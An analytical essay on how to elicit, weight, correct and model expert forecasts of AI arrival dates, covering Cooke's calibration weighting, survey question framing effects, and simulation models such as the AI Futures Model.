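Ten questions are a rough test, as Cooke acknowledges. If one of the three answers above Emil's 95% quantile had fallen in the band just below it, his calibration score would have risen to 0.10 and his weight from zero to 23%. Weights in real panels can be just as unstable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions. When they calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the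 weight ranged from zero to 100%.

### Whether the weights help

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. By Cooke's test, about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. To see whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving every imaginary expert a mix of good and bad answers. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than expected by chance, and the researchers estimated that luck could explain the differences between experts in only about a fifth of the studies.

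It is harder to show that giving better experts more weight improves the panel's answer. In 53 of 58 studies that Cooke lists, performance weights gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights. But those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results, which favors performance weights.

A fairer comparison sets the weights with some of the test questions and scores them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, setting the weights with every possible subset of 80% of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weights.

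All of that gain came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both did reasonably well, but a study with ten test questions leaves only two for each comparison, too few to reveal much miscalibration. Cooke and colleagues think the narrower ranges are worth the lower calibration score, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. That trade is less attractive for AI arrival dates, where the main worry is that ranges are already too narrow. The gain also depended on having at least one good expert. Performance weights typically gave 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times in the other studies.

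Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. Colson and Cooke review an analysis by Clemen, who left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others and tested them on the one left out. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they expanded the analysis to 40.

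Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In a simple example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the weights look bad on every toss. The objection has some force, but the example is extreme because the heads and tails balance exactly. It also shows a weakness of performance weights, since a single result can swing them when there are few test questions.

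Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. On balance, the weights probably help, mostly by narrowing the range. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the two comparisons most favourable to it, but the data are public, so critics can check them.

### Correcting everyone's forecasts

Weights can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. In the study that Cooke lists as "Spain", the five experts' equally weighted forecast had a calibration score of about 0.00001. Performance weights raised it only to 0.00004.

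An alternative is to keep every expert and use past questions to correct their forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does this with its expert surveys. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 possible events with known outcomes, such as deadly violence over an election result. Experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% occurred.

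Little fitted a smooth curve that converts the experts' median probability for an event into how often such events had happened. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% occurred, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. The correction therefore lowers a forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, but leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged. Halving every probability would have worsened the forecasts that were already good.

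| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 |

The individual experts scored only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Little seems to have fitted and tested the correction on the same events, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Bright Line Watch still uses this kind of correction, and applied it to six forecasts in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

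The same idea applies to ranges. Suppose that on many test questions about dates, the true date came before a panel's 10% quantile 5% of the time and after its 90% quantile 30% of the time. If the panel now gives AGI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2060, the corrected chances are 5% by 2029 and 70% by 2060, so 2029 to 2060 becomes a 65% range instead of an 80% one. The correction puts 30% of the probability after 2060 but doesn't determine how that 30% is spread over later years, so the panel would have to say where the new 90% quantile falls, or whether it exists.

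### What could test a forecaster of AI dates

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, that included test questions. Besides asking when AI would be able to do various shares of human work, the survey asked for the probabilities of four developments within three years. Two concerned self-driving cars, and one concerned the quality of DeepMind's achievements. The fourth, which varied by conference, was either AI beating professionals at the video game Dota 2 or faked videos being used to influence American elections.

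Some of the answers to the test questions were still unknown when Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed the survey, so they instead flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of 0% or 100%. They reasoned that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. The flag helped to explain how wide the experts' ranges were for the most demanding kind of AI, but not consistently for the other kinds, and they called the result inconclusive.

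The shortcut is too crude for weighting. It flagged an expert who gave no chance that cars able to drive themselves anywhere would arrive by the end of 2021, and that forecast was correct. Waiting for all four outcomes wouldn't have helped much, because four probabilities can't show whether someone's ranges are too narrow. Cooke's method would need quantiles on about ten numerical questions.

Good test questions are also expensive to write. They have to come from the experts' own field, and the experts mustn't know the answers. For a study of a parasite that infects oysters, *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, two international specialists helped to write 15 test questions, and so could not join the panel themselves. For AI dates, several kinds of question are possible, and each has drawbacks:

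| Possible test question | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI test scores or company revenues next year | Many answers arrive quickly | One surprise can affect them all |
| Dates of particular AI feats in the next five years | Asks for a date, as the real question does | Slow, and some feats may not happen in time |
| Dates in the history of other technologies | The answers already exist | Tests knowledge of history more than of AI |
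| Unpublished results held by AI companies | Recent, and unknown to outsiders | Companies must agree to share them |

Cooke's method treats test questions as independent, which is a serious problem when the answers all depend on the same surprise. If ten test scores moved so closely together that all ten always landed in the same band of an expert's forecasts, the expert's calibration score in any one year could never exceed about 0.001, even if the expert were perfectly calibrated over many years. A cut-off of 0.05 would always exclude the expert. AI test scores are not that closely linked, but one new training method can raise many of them at once, so a panel should draw its test questions from different subjects and, if possible, different years.

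The biggest weakness of test questions is that someone calibrated about next year may not be calibrated about 2050. Forecasting next year's scores mostly requires knowing the current trend and how much results vary around it. A range for AGI also depends on whether the trend can continue for decades, and on whether high scores lead to AI that can do most human work. In the factory simulation, a correction learned from forecasts one day ahead would have been far too small for forecasts three days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found almost no relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts as a central gap in AGI forecasting, and more questions about next year would fill only part of it.

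Bright Line Watch set a sensible precedent. Its experts also estimated how likely various attempts to undermine democracy would be to succeed if made. The group suspected that these estimates were too pessimistic as well, but left them uncorrected because it had no past forecasts of that type. A panel on AI could use test questions to identify members whose ranges rarely contain the answer, and give them feedback or less weight. But a good record of predicting AI test scores a year ahead doesn't justify letting one or two experts determine the panel's range for AGI.

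## How the form of a date question changes the answer

The wording of a question about AI arrival dates can affect the answer more than who is asked. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, two ways of asking when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive gave answers 17 years apart. By comparison, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

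### Fixing the years or fixing the probabilities

Respondents to a *fixed-years* question give the probability of arrival by a stated year, while respondents to a *fixed-probabilities* question give the year by which arrival reaches a stated probability. Both answers are points on the same cumulative curve, so someone with settled beliefs should answer the two forms consistently. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to each form. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with fixed probabilities and in 34 years with fixed years.

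Those figures come from curves that the researchers fitted and averaged. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any such processing:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

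For HLMI, one form of the question gave a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and the other gave 30%. For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance at 40 years and the other group reached it at 50. Straight lines between the fixed-probabilities answers give a 23% chance within 50 years, over twice the other group's 10%. So the form did affect the FAOL answers. These comparisons are fairer than setting the fixed-probabilities group's 50% chance in 70 years against the other group's 10% chance within 50, which makes the effect look larger even though both answers could lie on one steep curve.

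The same effect appears in other surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found a difference between the two forms on every prediction question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), using a 2019 survey, found that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. In its statistical model, which included respondents' demographics, only the form of the question significantly predicted the length of their timelines.

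The cause is uncertain, but the two forms may lead people to answer in different ways. When the question fixes the probabilities, people have to supply their own number of years. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The median answer of 20 years for HLMI fits that pattern.

Asking a fixed-probabilities question also assumes that the event will happen. A sceptic can answer 0% to every fixed-years question, but has no such easy answer when asked how many years it will be until arrival is 90% likely. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to that question for FAOL was 100 years, while the mean was about a million. Some respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

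### Which form is more accurate

The 2023 survey can't show which form is more accurate, because neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived. The gap between the two groups shows only that at least one form gives the wrong date. Grace and colleagues therefore gave both forms equal weight. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* did the same, noting that earlier forecasting research had found such differences but gave no clear guidance on which form to prefer.

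Researchers could compare the two groups' accuracy by scoring their forecasts for the survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, as AI achieves them. However, the result would depend heavily on which tasks they scored. Fixed-probabilities answers are generally earlier, so they would tend to score better on mathematics, where AI has recently outpaced forecasts, and worse wherever progress has been slow. A fair test would need many tasks with fast progress and many with slow progress, and would have to score each forecast's whole range as well as its middle.

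A later survey suggests that the form can change the width of a range without moving its middle. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it could feel and perceive. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%. The two forms' median dates did not differ significantly, but the average curves had different shapes:

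| AI has subjective experience by | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2034 | 38% | 28% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% |
| 2200 | 73% | 88% |

Interpolating between the years that Dreksler and colleagues report gives a 50% range of about 2033 to 2092 when the question fixes the probabilities, and about 2027 to some time after 2200 when it fixes the years. Part of that width comes from disagreement between people, since the curves are averages, and forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience may not behave like forecasts of AI ability. Still, if stated ranges are usually too narrow, the fixed-years form is worth testing because it produces wider ones.

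The fixed-probabilities form in this survey didn't let people answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made the dates too early. In a separate question, at least half of the public respondents gave a chance of 25% or more that AI would never have subjective experience. Nobody who believes that can consistently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it, yet the public respondents' median answer was 2075.

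It is easy to include "never" as an answer to a date question. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they let them choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

### Tasks or occupations

The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) are 69 years apart, a much larger gap than the one between the two forms. The dates were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although FAOL should logically come no later than HLMI.

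Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" does. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

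Examples in a question can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events.

In a third approach to the date, researchers in the 2023 survey estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is closer to the direct forecast for HLMI (24 years) than to the one for FAOL (93 years). However, the extrapolation treats each area separately, and machines could do everything only once the last area reached human level.

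Readers rarely see this disagreement. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave the dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other 13 gave neither.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel tries to get more careful answers than a one-off survey can. Its monthly surveys, described by Murphy and colleagues, have five or six questions, each with background information, past figures where they exist, and rules for deciding the outcome. Experts earn $2,000 for twelve surveys over a year, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each.

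Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute awards prizes for the best explanations as well as for accuracy. It uses proper scoring rules, under which panelists get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could weaken this incentive, because someone who wants to come first may do better with an extreme forecast. The AGI question poses a further difficulty because its outcome depends on what panelists themselves say in later years.

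For most uncertain quantities, the panel asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles instead of a 90% range. This leaves out the outer quantiles, which people judge worst but planners most need. The panel's median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but they don't show when the chance reaches 10%. To draw the rest of each person's curve, the institute fits a standard distribution to the three quantiles, though Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

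The panel's AGI question has two parts. Panelists first give the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, then give quantiles for the date assuming it does. Those who doubt that AGI will arrive by then can express this in the first part instead of inventing a distant year. The median expert gave 80%, then 2039, 2050 and 2065. Combining the two parts moves that expert's median from 2050 to about 2057.

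The other outright quantiles move too. An outright chance of 25% corresponds to 25 ÷ 80, or about 31%, on the curve for the date if AGI arrives. If that curve rises evenly between the stated years, it reaches 31% in about 2042. The same calculation puts the outright 75% quantile at about 2091. The outright 50% range is therefore 49 years wide, while the range that assumes AGI arrives this century, 2039 to 2065, is 26 years wide. A newspaper that reported the narrower range without stating that assumption would make the panel seem almost twice as sure as it is.

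The answer to the first part also strongly affects the outright median. With the same three quantiles, a 90% chance of arrival before 2100 would put the median in 2053, a 70% chance in 2063 and a 60% chance in 2077. If the chance were below 50%, the median would not fall before 2100.

The AGI question asked for years at fixed probabilities, whereas the panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems asked for probabilities at fixed years, so the form of the question may explain part of any difference between the two forecasts. Two other questions in the Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked about AGI suggest how large such differences can be. Both concerned the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, which was 1.5 hours in April 2026. One asked what the length would be at the end of 2026, and the other asked when it would reach eight hours.

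| Group | Expected by end of 2026 | Eight hours, if that pace continues | Eight hours, when asked for a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Summer 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | End of 2027 | 2037 |

The third column assumes that the length keeps growing by the same percentage each month. Forecasters may have expected growth to slow, which could easily explain the superforecasters' answers and perhaps the experts'. The public's answers would require growth to slow to less than a sixth of its earlier rate as soon as 2027 began. It seems more likely that many people answered the two questions without comparing them.

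### From three answers to a curve

A person's three answers give three points, but researchers need a whole curve to combine the two forms of the question or to find the probability for other years. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a *gamma distribution*, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for its scale, so researchers can fit it exactly to any two points, but it will usually miss a third.

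A gamma distribution can't match all three median fixed-probabilities answers for FAOL, which were 40 years for 10%, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. If it matches the first two, it reaches 90% at about 112 years, so its 10% to 90% range is about 12 years wider than the range in the answers.

When no curve fits all three points exactly, the fitted curve depends on how the software measures error. Grace and colleagues' method minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when the three points were hard to fit, this method often produced a curve that matched two of them but not the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The method counts this the same as any other ten-point miss, even though the chance of a later arrival falls from one in ten to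 one in 5,000.

Adamczewski recommends *log loss* instead, a measure that penalises false certainty much more heavily. For each point it adds

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is the stated probability and *q* the fitted one. Compared with a perfect fit, moving from 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much to the log loss as moving from 50% to 60%. A computer that minimises log loss therefore can't ignore the outer answers so cheaply.

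Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fitted curves were extremely poor. Yet neither fitting with log loss nor using flexible curves that pass through all three points changed the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two question forms, but a gamma curve can seriously misrepresent one person's 80% range.

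Flexible curves don't always fit people's answers. Dreksler and colleagues tried up to four types of curve on each person's answers and left 9% of people out of that part of the analysis because none fitted closely enough. A curve can also pass exactly through three points and be wrong everywhere else.

This matters most for years beyond those in the question. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. A gamma distribution through those two points reaches 50% after about 158 years, though the survey asked these people about nothing more than 50 years away. Like any ordinary probability curve, it eventually rises to 100%, so it treats any unstated belief that FAOL will never happen as a prediction of a very late date.

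### A better date question

These problems suggest asking for the date in both forms, with room for "never", and then showing people where their answers conflict. A questioner could proceed as follows:

1. Define arrival, stating whether it includes physical work and whether it requires machines to be in use or only to be capable.
2. Ask for the probability that it never happens.
3. Ask for the probability that it happens by 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100.
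4. Ask for the years by which it is 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% likely, and accept "no such year" as an answer.
5. Plot all the answers on one chart, point out any conflicts, and let the person revise them and explain the changes.

Suppose a forecaster, Fay, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2040, 55% by 2060 and 75% by 2100, and a 15% chance of never arriving. Asked for the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, she answers 2029, 2042 and 2090. The chart would show her two conflicts. First, her 15% for "never" limits the chance of arrival to 85%, so it can't reach 90% by 2090 or any other year. Second, if her probabilities rise evenly between 2040 and 2060, they reach 50% in 2055, 13 years later than the year she named. Only Fay can say which answers are closer to what she thinks.

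The outer quantiles are worth asking for, even though people judge them badly, because the fixed-years answers can be used to check them. Fay's two answers about the early end nearly agree. She gave 2029 as the year by which the chance reaches 10%, and she gave a 10% chance by 2030. If she had given only a 3% chance by 2030, the two answers would contradict each other, and the questioner would know not to rely on her early end yet.

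The panel's software already rejects quantiles that are out of order and lets people drag their forecasts on a chart, so most of this would be a modest addition. But it would take longer, and panelists have only 30 to 40 minutes for five or six questions, so it may be best to save the full version for the one or two dates that matter most.

Half of the respondents should give years before probabilities, in case the first set of answers influences the second. The questioner should also keep everyone's original answers, because only those can be compared with earlier surveys. If most people who notice a conflict between their answers abandon their years and keep their probabilities, that would be some evidence that fixed-years questions come closer to what people believe, although their beliefs could still be wrong.

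## Ranges computed from a model of AI progress

Forecasters can also get a range without asking anyone to name a date. Someone instead gives a range for each factor the date depends on, such as how fast computing power will grow, how quickly AI's abilities will improve, and how capable an AI must be to count as transformative. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*). If a tenth of the simulated dates fall before 2028, the 10% quantile is 2028.

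### The AI Futures Model

A detailed current example is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company developing AGI. The calculation starts from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, and runs roughly as follows:

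1. The forecaster estimates how fast this task length is doubling, and whether later doublings will be easier or harder than earlier ones.
2. The forecaster estimates how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage.
3. From these, the model calculates how much *effective compute* an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute is computing power, adjusted upwards as better algorithms make more of it.
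4. The model projects effective compute forward from forecasts of chips and research staff, and from an estimate of how much AI will speed up its own development.
5. The Automated Coder arrives when the projection reaches the required level.

Later stages cover AI that can replace all human AI researchers, and then AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Data support some of the inputs, but the rest are intuitive guesses.

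Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each ran the model with their own inputs, then adjusted the result by hand to get what they call an "all-things-considered" forecast. Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 and a 90% quantile of 2062. His adjusted forecast had a 10% quantile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90% quantile of 2085. He moved the dates later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

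Adjustments can also make a forecast date earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's adjusted median for AI that matches top experts was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. Lifland expected AI's effects on chip development and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, to speed up the later stages.

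Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published three adjusted forecasts for the Automated Coder that August:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters used the same equations, and the early ends of their ranges are within five months of each other, but the late ends are forty years apart. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project explains that Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The late end of such a range therefore depends heavily on direct judgement, which the model was supposed to supplement. All three forecasts also assume that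 AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow it down would need later dates.

### One input that can move the date by decades

The model's predecessors, which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, drew a long critique from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. About 40% of the simulations assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before. The 10% was fixed, although most other inputs had ranges. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, regardless of the starting length or the length an automated coder needs. When one reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

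A calculation shows how much depends on that number. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and the next doubling of task length will take five months. Reaching tasks of about one working year (2,048 hours) takes 11 doublings, and reaching tasks of 128 working years takes 18.

| Each doubling takes | Time to one working year | Time to 128 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
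| The same time | 4.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.7 years | 19.0 years |

The guess about how long a task the AI must be able to do hardly affects the forecast in the top row but changes it by more than eleven years in the bottom row.

The AI Futures Model has the same sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one input could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, assuming a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one delayed it by five years, to 2034. Past data don't show which assumption is right. Titotal fitted two curves closely to METR's eleven data points, but by 2030 one gave an infinite task length and the other a few months.

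Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that several of the criticisms were correct, paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, and gave the 10% its own uncertainty range. They defended shrinking doubling times, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because the longer project needs few new skills. They also thought it better to estimate an important factor by intuition than to leave it out for lack of data. They said that even with no shrinkage, their other assumptions implied more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

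They have a point, since a constant doubling time is an assumption too. But titotal's objection matters more for the width of the range than for its middle. If several curves fit the data about equally well, the range has to cover the dates that all of them imply. The original range covered them poorly. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, the new version gave only a 9% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the old version's median date. Most of the shift came from correcting how the model worked, not from new evidence about AI.

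### Why a computed range can still be too narrow

Some inputs come from the same kind of judgement as a directly stated date, so they probably have the same faults. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* depends partly on how much of an AI's writing a judge would have to read to tell it reliably from an expert's. The default range for this, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words), comes from a poll of Epoch's staff. Forecasters may also choose inputs that give the date they already expect. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have done this subconsciously, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

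Treating the inputs as independent can narrow the range further. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs ten more doublings of task length, with an 80% range of 5 to 20, and that each doubling will take five months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 10. Multiplying the medians gives 50 months, or 4.2 years. Each input's 80% range runs from half its median to twice its median. If the uncertainty in both inputs follows a bell curve on a log scale and their correlation is *r*, the 80% range for the time until arrival extends by a factor of 2<sup>√(2 + 2*r*)</sup> on each side of the median.

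| Correlation between the inputs | 80% range for the date |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.6 to 11.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 to 13.8 years |
| 1 | 1.0 to 16.7 years |

The late dates come from simulations in which many doublings are needed and each one is slow. If the two inputs are independent, both exceed their 90% quantiles 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they do so about 3% of the time. Overprecision in the inputs also makes the output range too narrow. If both input ranges should have been 50% wider on the log scale, so should the output range, which would then run from 1.0 to 18.1 years even with no correlation.

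Real inputs are likely to be correlated because one belief can affect several of them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened both the doubling time and the task length required, partly because of the same new AI models. The AI Futures Model includes some correlations, such as between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at choosing experiments. METR's simpler model draws its basic assumptions independently. In that model, the date when AI does 99% of AI research falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and research also gets much harder, so the late end of the model's range depends heavily on how often those two occur together.

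The model may also have the wrong form, and running more simulations can't reveal this because they all use the same equations. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their simulated forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They concluded that the model had been wrong but could not settle why. One miss could still be bad luck, and METR's estimate is uncertain.

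Keeping only the simulations that matched the new speed-up gave a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace all human AI researchers. Simpler extrapolations in the same update gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Selecting simulations still relies on the equations that had just failed, so the simpler methods are a useful check.

Other critics question parts of the model that stay fixed when its ranges are computed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to expert at everything as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect AGI much later often think that step depends on slowly collecting data in other fields, and METR's finding about Anthropic is not evidence for or against that view.

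*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) questions the measurements that the model starts from. Task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work is the right measure and the doubling time is four months, the arrival date is about 20 months later. The delay is longer if real-world task lengths are growing more slowly, as Naam believes.

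### An outside check on the late end

A forecaster can decide how much probability to keep for late dates by asking what to believe without any detailed theory of AI progress. The researcher Tom Davidson did this in 2021 with *semi-informative priors*, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

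The simplest version is *Laplace's rule of succession*, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 65 years without AGI, counting from the field's founding conference in 1956, the chance for the next year is 1 in 67. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore chose a much lower starting chance, based on how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken. If the chance in the first year is *f*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is

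1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

A starting chance of 1 in 300 falls to 1 in 365 after 65 failures. The total chance over the fifteen years to 2036 is then about 4%, which matches Davidson's central estimate for yearly trials.

Trials can also be defined by research or computing power instead of years. Counting every 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as a trial gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and counting every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system gave 15%. The average of these two estimates and the one based on years is 9%. After further adjustments, such as allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson's overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

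These figures are a poor guide to the early end of a range, because they ignore how close AI already is to the goal. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term probabilities too high, but it probably makes them too low now that AI is speeding up its own development. The figures are more useful for the late end, as a rough idea of what to expect if the detailed model is wrong. Suppose a simulation puts 5% of the probability after 2050, and Davidson's curve puts 89% there. A forecaster who gives the simulation 90% of the weight and the curve 10% gets 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 89%, or 13%, which moves the 90% quantile beyond 2050. The 10% weight is a judgement, but so is leaving the curve out, which gives it a weight of zero.

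### When splitting the date helps

Splitting the date into parts helps most when people can measure the parts and know more about them than about the date, as with growth in computing power. An earlier model of Davidson's gave 2040 for AGI, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than it had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer figures. Someone who had only said "2040" would have had no comparable way to work out how far to move the date. Splitting also shows where two forecasters disagree and which inputs are worth studying further.

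Computing a range from a model gives false precision when the answer depends mainly on an input that nobody can measure, such as the task length that would mean coding is fully automated. Adding more inputs doesn't fix this. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, while METR's has eight and took about 15 hours to build and write up, yet it also gives a date in the early 2030s, with a median of 2032 for AI doing 99% of AI research. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks if they share assumptions. In August, the AI Futures forecasters were somewhat encouraged that three ways of estimating the Automated Coder's date gave similar answers, but all three used the same projections of computing power, and the same people supplied the inputs.

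METR's model also assumes that progress neither stalls nor is deliberately slowed. Under that assumption, its author expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that a stall or deliberate slowdown will delay such AI past 2036 needs a 90% quantile later than 2036, even if the simulation gives an earlier date.

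## Scoring a range, including when nothing has happened yet

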